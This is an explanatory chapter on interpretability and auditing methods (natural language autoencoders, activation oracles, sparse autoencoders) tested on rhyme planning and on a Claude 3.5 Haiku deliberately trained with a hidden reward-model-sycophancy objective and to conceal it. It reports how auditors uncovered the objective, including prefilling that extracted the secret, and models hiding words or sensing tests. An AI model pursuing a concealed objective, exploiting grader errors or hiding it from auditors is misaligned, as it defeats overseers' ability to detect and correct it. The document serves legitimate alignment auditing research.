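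Unlike an SAE, an NLA is built on human language from the start. It is first trained on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model might be computing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Claude is also instructed to include expectations about the text to come, which should make an NLA particularly good at reporting a planned rhyme, though it might be worse at reporting a plan that is not about the next few words.

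The NLA can combine words freely, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each concept. But a description with an FVE of 0.7 can omit a small but important part of the activation, just as a set of features can. Each description also takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing the activation at every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6 and used a verbaliser to describe the activation at the newline. The description included a rabbit in nearly every paragraph, suggested endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit", and a mention of a habit. The verbaliser also invented some details, such as "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives as an example of a false claim. It could likewise have guessed the rabbit from the carrot, so the researchers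 needed to test whether the model was using what the verbaliser described.

They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, then added it to the model's activation at the newline:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\mathrm{edited}}) - R(z_{\mathrm{original}}), \qquad h \;\to\; h + \alpha\, \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

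The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push relative to the length of the activation. Using the difference helps because anything the two descriptions share, such as the white jacket, should largely cancel out.

At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers, and one line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were partly incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

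The researchers also tried direct patching, in which they replaced the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imprecise. Direct patching did consistently produce "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they used an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan using features.

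The failure on Opus makes the steering result less convincing. Suppose the activation has length 1 and the reconstructions for "rabbit" and "mouse" are 0.2 apart. Patching would change the rabbit part by about 0.2, its natural size, but steering at strength 0.5 would push two and a half times as far in the same direction. The 0.2 is made up, but two descriptions that differ in only a few words probably do have similar reconstructions. The steering result shows that this direction can change the rhyme, but not that the model normally relies on it at this layer.

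Steering towards "mouse" might also just make the word more likely anywhere in the line, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. They point to another experiment, where the user asked for an odd number but the prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave more odd numbers, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. Because the edit did not contain the answer it produced, this is good evidence that descriptions can capture more than an upcoming word, though the model's behaviour here was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

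The evidence of planning in the couplet is stronger for Claude 3.5 Haiku than for Opus. In Haiku, the researchers traced how the planned word affected the middle of the line, and they sampled 500 lines for each intervention to see how the line's structure changed. The Opus experiment mainly tested the ending.

### Models that rhyme without this plan

A good rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it. Given the same first line, the small Google model Gemma-2-2B Instruct wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which looks as well planned as Claude's line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports no evidence of planning in this case, and its working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised the line.

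Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, steering at the newline towards "around" made 703 of 720 lines start with that word, but the lines did not then rhyme with it. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the poem's original rhyme, whereas Claude had put the injected word at the end of the line.

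When Jacopin excluded lines that had already used the injected word, the number ending in the injected rhyme fell from 20 to 4. Including those lines would have misleadingly shown a rise from 21 to 38.

Jacopin's method for finding features may also have affected the result. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a finished rhyme, which can lead to features that act well in advance. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these models and searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such features tend to act on the next token, so the search would have missed a plan stored in some other form.

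Jacopin therefore ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that needed no features, so a gap in a dictionary couldn't explain the result. The test used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third line. When Jacopin copied the newline's activations at every layer from the first poem into the second, the second poem's fourth line took the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without copying. The copied activations differed slightly from the ones they replaced, so the newline held some information about the rhyme word, but the model made little or no use of it to choose the next rhyme.

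Larger models give mixed results. *Where's the Plan?* used probes and patching, while Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked at SAE features for words that rhyme with "night":

| Model | Signs of the coming rhyme at the newline | Effect of changing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Probes can read it | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B | Probes can read it | Almost none |
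| Llama-3.1-70B | Probes can read it | Almost none |
| Gemma 2 9B | The "night" feature is active | Steering can change the rhyme |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The "night" feature is no more active than for other rhymes | Steering does not work |

The Qwen and Llama models in the first study keep using the last word of the first line as they write. Gemma-3-27B does this in its earlier layers, but from around layer 30 it uses the newline instead. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the largest Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma model. An auditor with only the probe results might have concluded that all three of the largest models kept a plan at the newline.

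The features that represent a rhyme can also be harder to name than those for "rabbit". In the Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied, separate features represented the vowel and the final consonant of a rhyme such as "-ayed". The texts that activated these features most strongly were often word fragments that spelled the same sound in different ways. Hanna and Ameisen wrote a rule to find such features automatically, but it missed many of them. An auditor looking for a feature for a whole word would have found little at the end of the first line.

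Steering these sound features made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models had selected a sound in advance without clearly fitting the line to it, so they met only the first half of Hanna and Ameisen's test.

### What made "rabbit" recognisable

The plan in Claude was easy to name because its content was a word. The tokens that a feature promotes gave the researchers a direct clue to its label, and the NLA could write "rabbit" in its description. The sound fragments in Qwen-3 show that even a familiar kind of plan is harder to recognise without such a clue.

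Lindsey and colleagues did not expect to find a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the attribution graph showed that they were wrong. They value this kind of exploration because they think forming the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. But neither experiment required anyone to recognise an unfamiliar kind of plan. Lindsey and colleagues already had the concept of planning a rhyme and had chosen a task that would distinguish it from improvisation. The later team knew what the plan was likely to contain and which token to read.

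The outcome also came only one line later. Lindsey and colleagues could wait for "rabbit", trace back from it, and generate hundreds of alternative lines to check their account. An auditor looking for a hidden goal may have no single word to start from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a broader action instead, such as a refusal or a suggestion. The auditor would then need to find a direction in the activations that represented the action, and might have to train a probe to do so. That would again require choosing a concept in advance.

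An NLA removes part of this difficulty because it can describe the activation at the newline before the model writes the second line, without anyone asking about rhymes. The description is still limited to what the verbaliser can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable", such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour that a model has learned but cannot report. The description of an activation that carries such information might leave it out or replace it with something more familiar. The couplet could not test for this, because the verbaliser already had the word "rabbit".

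## Checking whether a translation of activations is right

Training rewards an NLA for descriptions that let its reconstructor rebuild the activation, but an auditor needs true descriptions. In August 2026, researchers tested how closely these goals are linked by training an NLA whose first training examples were deliberately false.

### An NLA that started from false descriptions

The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, with Anthropic's released code. They changed only the guesses that Claude writes for the warm start, and trained a control NLA on ordinary guesses.

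For one NLA, the researchers ended every guess with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. Reinforcement learning ran for 780 steps, and the sentence had disappeared from all the descriptions before step 100. For another NLA, Claude worked praise of Carthage into its guesses, for example by comparing a list in the passage to Carthage's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage. The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions, since praise of Carthage takes up space without helping the reconstructor to rebuild any particular activation.

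In the main experiment, Claude wrote false statements related to each passage, so they changed with the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. But Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, so the examples were not entirely false.

To compare the results, Claude Opus 4.8 split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new passages into separate claims and judged whether each was true of the passage. The researchers called the claims it judged true "plausible".

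| | Control | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the control, although fewer than 1% of its claims were plausible. Reinforcement learning also made the control's claims less plausible than they had been after the warm start.

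The researchers suggest that the reconstructor may rely mostly on a few true words. In earlier tests, the last paragraph of a description, which covers the final token, mattered far more to reconstruction than the rest. When the researchers trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims may be false in a consistent way, which the reconstructor can learn to decode.

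A code of this kind could work perfectly. Suppose a verbaliser always wrote "Portugal" for Peru and "Japan" for Bolivia. A reconstructor that had learned these substitutions would lose nothing. In general, let $V$ be a verbaliser, $R$ its reconstructor, and $\pi$ any rule that exchanges descriptions without turning two of them into the same one. A second pair can then apply the rule and undo it:

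$$V'(h) = \pi(V(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z)), \qquad \text{so} \qquad R'(V'(h)) = R(V(h)).$$

Both pairs give the same reconstructions, and therefore the same FVE, even if every description from one pair is true and every one from the other is false. Accurate reconstruction therefore can't identify the correct translation, just as correct labels couldn't reveal that the SmartVault reporter had mistaken a lamp for the diamond. A real NLA is somewhat more likely to use words in their ordinary sense, because both of its models can already use English when training starts. But training also penalises large departures from the warm start, whose descriptions were false in this case.

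The result comes from one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic had used. Claims were judged plausible if they were true of the text, because nobody knows the true content of the activations. A claim that is false of the passage could in principle describe something Qwen represented, though that is hard to believe of the Portuguese fishing villages. The experiment also compares a poor translator with a much worse one, since more than nine-tenths of the control's claims were implausible too.

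### Identifying an activation and describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument. Reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, but a description can do this and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can direct someone to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

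*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this gap in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then compared the results with the real activation. The NLA's own description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself that had one claim altered. Guessing would give 50%, which was within the margin of error.

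In one conversation, the altered copy only changed "trademark" to "copyright". Changes like this moved the reconstruction an average of 0.06 degrees further from the real activation, while light rewording that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees. The judge was therefore more sensitive to wording than to truth, even though it could compare each candidate with the activation itself, which no human reader can do.

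The test relied on the NLA's original description being true. If a claim was already wrong before it was altered, the judge had to choose between two false statements, so the 60.2% may underestimate how well it detects the truth. All the altered claims were about the text of the conversation, so an auditor could check them by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model planned or intended.

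### What Anthropic found in its own NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had themselves reported that NLAs make many false claims. In their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about the people or things it mentioned and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention. This NLA was more truthful than the Qwen control but worse at reconstruction, with an FVE of 0.61.

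To find out which claims to trust, they compared NLA descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text. Claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the results for single texts were too noisy to verify individual claims. In audits, they therefore read the descriptions for themes and repeated points.

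They also checked whether the two halves of the NLA were passing information in a hidden code. If so, the FVE should drop sharply when a description is reworded without changing its meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French all caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But it doesn't rule out a code made of consistent false statements, because a code that always used "Portugal" to mean Peru would survive translation into French.

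Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on other evidence for them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so the team suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English and left the answers in the original language. They then found such data. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

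They had no such confirmation when NLA descriptions suggested that Claude thought it was being tested. The descriptions showed signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned being tested. The signs became more common when researchers steered Claude towards awareness of testing, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would produce the same results. The experiments therefore show that the NLA tracks something related to testing, but not that it correctly describes a belief.

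None of these checks can reveal what a description leaves out, such as information that a model uses but cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this has not been an obstacle in their audits so far. But other methods can sometimes detect a hidden trigger that the model cannot report, which is a reason to use them alongside an NLA.

### Rewarding more than reconstruction

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Claude check an NLA's claims against the text and reward the accurate ones. When they did this throughout training, the NLA became vague. Given a notice for a Korean language event at Cornell, an ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with this reward mentioned an academic event in a "likely university setting". When they added the reward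 only for the last 50 steps, claims about the text became substantially more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

They also found that more training on reconstruction can make an NLA less useful. All their measures improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the NLA's reconstructions kept improving, but it got worse at naming the method Qwen3-8B had used to solve a maths problem and the period in which a book was written. The NLA may leave such information out of a short description because it contributes too little to reconstruction.

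Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, attribute part of the problem to asking for a single reconstruction. Suppose one description fits activations that equal −1 or 1 with equal probability. Another fits activations that are usually 0 but equal −2 or 2 with probability one-eighth each. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so reconstruction doesn't reward telling the two cases apart. Lek and colleagues instead trained NLAs to distinguish whole ranges of possible activations. In three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims. They found that such claims increased under ordinary training, whereas Anthropic's team had found a roughly constant rate.

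Better tests would use activations with known contents. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this with artificial stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates. The templates make it possible to check each claim against what an activation at that point could contain, but nobody can do this for an unknown plan.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Anthropic describes how researchers trained these oracles on activations paired with questions whose answers they already knew, such as whether a text was positive. The oracles also learned to predict the words before or after the point an activation came from.

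The researchers then tried the oracles on four auditing tasks unlike the ones they were trained on. In one, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of the four tasks, although they were trained only on activations from the models before those models learned their secrets.

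A correct answer doesn't prove that the oracle read it in the activation. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several facts about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle might draw this conclusion itself and attribute it to the model. The nonlinear probes for Othello raised the same worry, and an oracle can compute far more than a probe.

An oracle can also infer the nearby text from an activation and guess the answer from that text, as any reader could. It would then resemble the SmartVault's human simulator. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the describing model could learn from the input alone.

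A 2026 trial tested this by holding the nearby text constant. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. In one pair, the complete problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions. The activations differed even though the tokens were identical. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing, it answered that something was.

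This is strong evidence that the oracle was insensitive to the difference. But Qwen may not have detected that the problem was missing a fact, in which case its activations might have contained no representation of the gap for the oracle to report.

In other parts of the trial, the researchers asked the oracle for the answers to sums before the model had written them, and it kept giving 10 or 12, even when the answer was −8,369. When they asked why the model was about to backtrack in the middle of its reasoning, about 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, or about 5% excluding those a language model could guess from the preceding text. The oracle did better when the researchers steered Qwen very slightly towards talking like a pirate, detecting the change while the model's text still looked almost normal.

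*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some of the poor results came from how researchers used and scored the oracles. When asked whether a model was giving an answer to please the user, an oracle said "no" so often that it was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "yes" a higher probability for a real case than for a false one 83% of the time. An oracle that saw the last 50 activations also explained changes of mind better than Qwen3-8B did from the full text, whereas one that saw a single activation did worse.

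Bauer and colleagues trained new oracles on questions that were hard to answer from the preceding text, gave them activations from several layers, and had them practise on the model's own reasoning instead of web pages. The score on their set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new oracles were much better at giving different answers for identical tokens from different contexts, but they still often made false claims. In an early comparison, a model that read the text without activations did about as well as an oracle, though the researchers did not trust that result enough to present it as strong evidence.

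There is better evidence that NLAs reveal information that a model does not give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. Under nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, it judged these more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the NLA for this. The NLA was less helpful for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

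### Confidence, agreement and a shared blind spot

Repeating a question can help filter out guesses. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but they discarded four-fifths of the cases.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, compared five ways to estimate how likely an oracle is to be right. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one. When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement among 20 answers worked best. Asking it to state its confidence was useless. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar plan can't use the best method, because listing the possible answers requires the concept the auditor lacks.

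Agreement also fails as a check if the oracle makes the same mistake every time. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "moon", and then trained oracles on each version. An oracle trained on the model hiding "moon" became worse at finding "moon", but could still find other hidden words. It was usually confident in its wrong answers. A linear probe could still recover the word from the oracle's own activations, so the word was represented inside the oracle but missing from its answer. Removing the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers made the word easier to recover.

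These were artificial secrets in one small model. But an auditor who suspects a model of hiding something might well train an oracle on that model, which could give the oracle the same blind spot. The oracles in Anthropic's auditing tests were trained on the original model, which may have helped them.

### New words for a model's concepts

An NLA or an oracle has to describe activations in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues instead teach the model a new word, such as the one that led Gemma to suggest the odd synonym "lack". They call this neologism learning. They train only the new token's starting list of numbers, using requests such as "Give me a ~concept answer" paired with examples of the desired answers. Then they ask the model what the word means.

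To check the definition, they use a plug-in test. They put the definition in place of the new word and measure whether the model behaves in the same way. If $x$ is the average result with the definition, $x_{\text{base}}$ the result without any special request and $x_{\text{train}}$ the average in the training examples, the score is

$$\frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{train}} - x_{\text{base}}}.$$

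For "lack", where the training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, the score is $(15.8 - 42.9)/(1.2 - 42.9)$, or 65%. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on the work, reports that explicitly asking for a single sentence did not produce the same terse style. For Gemma, "lack" therefore captured something that the researchers' description had missed.

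For longer definitions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and a larger Google model summarised the answers.

| What the new word asks for | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

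Gemma had learned to use "like" as often as the examples did, but its definition reproduced only a third of the effect. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the larger model may have responded to how often "like" appeared in Gemma's answers, rather than to any explanation in them. This is a small, harmless example of a concept that a model can act on but describes badly.

The researchers chose most of these concepts themselves, and they always needed examples to teach the word. They came closer to a machine's own concept when they trained a word for answers that a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than Gemma's usual ones, a quality that people can't easily judge. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, and 28% of the time when it was given five examples instead. An auditor could use a word like this to ask for a behaviour without understanding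 what the answers had in common.

The plug-in test is stricter than reconstruction in one respect, because the definition has to work on the original model, which was not trained with a partner to decode it. But it tests how the model interprets the words, and a person may interpret them differently. "Lack" did fairly well on the test, yet few people who read that definition would have predicted the tiramisu recipe. An auditor would also need to check whether people can use a definition to predict what the model will do.

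## A hidden objective audited with and without the needed feature

Researchers can test an auditing tool on a model in which they have planted a secret. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Other researchers have since audited versions of this model with several dictionaries, some of which lacked a feature for the objective.

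### Training a model to please its graders

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that learns from human judgements to score the chatbot's answers. These scores are sometimes wrong, and a chatbot can raise its score by exploiting the errors. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would do this in general, giving whatever answers it had learned that reward models score highly, even when users would not want them. They call this objective reward-model sycophancy.

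The researchers invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that presented these biases as the findings of a University of Oxford study. The researchers trained Haiku on the documents and then trained it to act on 47 of the biases.

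The researchers held back the other five biases to see whether Haiku had learned an objective or just 47 habits. Haiku began to act on those five too. In another test, they gave it several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favour blocks of computer code. When they asked about a different article, on solar panels, Haiku put a needless code block in its answer. Articles about the tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect, so general suggestibility does not explain the result. Models not trained on the documents behaved this way much less.

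At first, the model sometimes admitted what it was doing. The researchers therefore made one of the 47 biases a severe penalty for mentioning reward-model errors, and they included in the training attempts to extract the secret.

Marks and colleagues say a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective in many settings, including new ones. This definition does not require the model to represent the objective internally, so their tests of behaviour could not show that its activations contained a plan.

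### Four teams

The teams knew nothing about the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. They had about a day to look for anything worrying, and then up to two days to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. That habit was one of the five held-out biases. To succeed, a team had to attribute it to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and list more than 90% of those biases.

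Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data. The data included about 4.5 million passages of general text, and one in 10,000 was a synthetic document. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages.

| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
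| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then an SAE feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Hints from the model, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find them | 14+ | 70+ |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the features active at the final full stop. After nearly 200 features, the researcher found one that activated most strongly on training documents about reward-model bias. The organisers had planned only one team with SAEs, but they split it in two because this researcher, in New York, finished before most of the Californian members were awake. Team 1's 90 minutes is therefore the time of the fastest member of a larger group.

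Team 2 first catalogued strange behaviours and found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. Features with similar directions led the team to 44 training examples in which the organisers had accidentally left the model's hidden notes. The team then wrote a prompt listing the behaviours it had found. The eighth most active feature on this prompt was for reward-model bias.

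Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. The team had the model begin a private note about what it "should remember not to mention". About 11% of the replies mentioned reward models or this kind of training, although the researchers had trained the model to resist such attacks. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it instead found a synthetic document through an invented name that the language models used repeatedly.

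Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Unlike the other teams, it could not check the training data, so it could not rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained the model to perform each behaviour directly.

All three successful teams found the objective by reading the documents. Two of them used an SAE to find those documents, but no team worked out the objective from activations alone.

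### Reading the model or searching its data

The SAE's contribution looked less impressive when Marks and colleagues tried a much simpler method. In semantic search, a small language model turns a query and every document into lists of numbers, and ranks the documents by how close their lists are to the query's. When they used Team 1's sentence as the query, a synthetic document ranked 20th. This search does not use the audited model, so it cannot show what that model has learned. The SAE feature might likewise have responded only because the sentence and the documents were both about how AI systems behave.

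Other tests suggest that the SAE did more than this. Features for reward-model bias were active when the model wrote a recipe with chocolate in it, although nothing in the text mentioned AI. Semantic search usually failed on such examples. The researchers also looked at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Across 100 ordinary requests, 83 of the SAE's million features were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of those were for reward-model bias. An auditor could easily read through 83 features, though the researchers thought of looking there only after noticing one of them.

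This is the best evidence that the model represented the objective in ordinary conversations, before it began its answer. Steering with these features also strongly changed how likely the model was to produce the biased text. For some biases, however, strengthening the feature made the biased text less likely, so the features' labels did not predict the direction of the effect. The researchers could not explain why this happened.

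### An SAE trained without the documents

Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same audit to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. Their agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single investigation found the objective 13% of the time. Investigations tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had also used this audit to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate its ability. In notes on the study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Boyer (2025) reports that the highest share of investigations to succeed was 44% and that agents seemed to need either semantic search or interpretability tools.

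Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken's agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one trained on text without the synthetic documents. The second SAE had no clear feature for reward-model bias.

This fits the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet. Under that rule, a dictionary with a million features in use has about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a million tokens. Suppose each passage has 1,000 tokens and each synthetic document has 50 tokens about reward-model bias (both numbers are invented). With one synthetic document in every 10,000 passages, one token in 200,000 is about reward-model bias, which is often enough for the dictionary to have a feature for it. Without those documents, the concept may be too rare to have one.

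Removing the documents also removed the texts that explain the feature. In the original audit, the passages where the feature was strongest described the whole scheme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the SAE was a complicated way of searching for incriminating data. In a real audit, such data might be very rare or absent from the auditor's sample. A model might also form an objective by combining hints from many documents, none of which states it.

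Training SAEs on more data did not always give better features. The SAEs in the original audit were trained on general text and some of the model's later training data, which included conversations. Marks and colleagues later found that SAEs trained only on the general text, including the synthetic documents, had better features for reward-model bias. One possible reason is that training on conversations causes the SAE to merge everything the model represents about the assistant into a few vague "assistant" features. The sparsity penalty could encourage this, just as it encourages absorption. Boyer similarly reports that agents did much worse when their interpretability tools used all three sets of training data. An objective that is active in almost every conversation may therefore be hard for an SAE to separate from the rest of the assistant's character.

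### The objective in an NLA's words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE and an NLA at the same layer on generic text, without the synthetic documents. The SAE had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself. This fits the frequency rule too, because recipes with chocolate are common in ordinary text and discussions of reward-model bias are uncommon. The NLA's descriptions mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the user asked only a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?"

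They gave these tools to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked knowledge of the original audit. The agent succeeded if it established in its report that the audited model had learned of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in fewer than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the audited model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found this described as a known reward-model bias.

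| Tool | Text used to train it | What it contained about the objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Included the documents | Features for reward-model bias | Two human teams succeeded, and agents could |
| SAE | Left out the documents (Bricken and colleagues) | No clear feature | Agents failed |
| SAE | Generic text | Features for single biases | No reliable improvement |
| NLA | Generic text | Descriptions that named reward-model bias | 12–15% success without training data |

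The comparison between Bricken's two SAEs is good evidence that a coverage gap can determine the outcome of an audit. The NLA result is harder to compare because the later study used a different agent and changed the grading to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is also low for practical use. If each run had a 13% chance of success and the runs were independent, ten runs would include at least one correct report about 75% of the time, since $1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$. But the researchers could tell which reports were correct because they had planted the objective. An auditor of an ordinary model would have ten conflicting reports and no known objective to check them against.

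When agents could search the training data, the NLA's value depended on which data they had. The NLA raised the success rate of agents that had all the data. Agents that had only the general text, including the synthetic documents, did better still without an NLA. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, so the NLA was nearly a distraction. Agents with all the data mostly looked through the later training, where they expected the problem to be. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more individual biases. It mainly helped them connect a bias they had already noticed to the objective behind it.

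### The layer and the starting weights

The NLA read activations from just before the middle of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose this layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias there, so the successful agents benefited from a choice that relied on knowing the answer. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. The researchers had used that later layer to train the NLAs for their other evaluations, and an auditor who did the same would probably have found the specific biases but missed the objective.

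The NLA also started from the audited model's weights, which already held information about the Oxford study even though the NLA's training text contained none. The SAE, by contrast, had to learn every feature from the activations it saw. Starting from the weights is reasonable for an audit, since a developer always has them, but it makes a correct description harder to interpret. A verbaliser that detects chocolate in an unsuitable recipe could fill in the rest of the description from information about the study in its weights, even if the activation contained nothing about reward models.

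The difference between layers is some evidence against this. The NLAs at the later layer presumably started with the same knowledge and often detected the specific biases, so they could have made the same guess, but they did not mention reward models. This suggests that the descriptions at the earlier layer depended on something in the activations. The argument would be stronger if mentions of reward models had risen steadily during training, but they jumped about halfway through and then fell, and the researchers do not know why.

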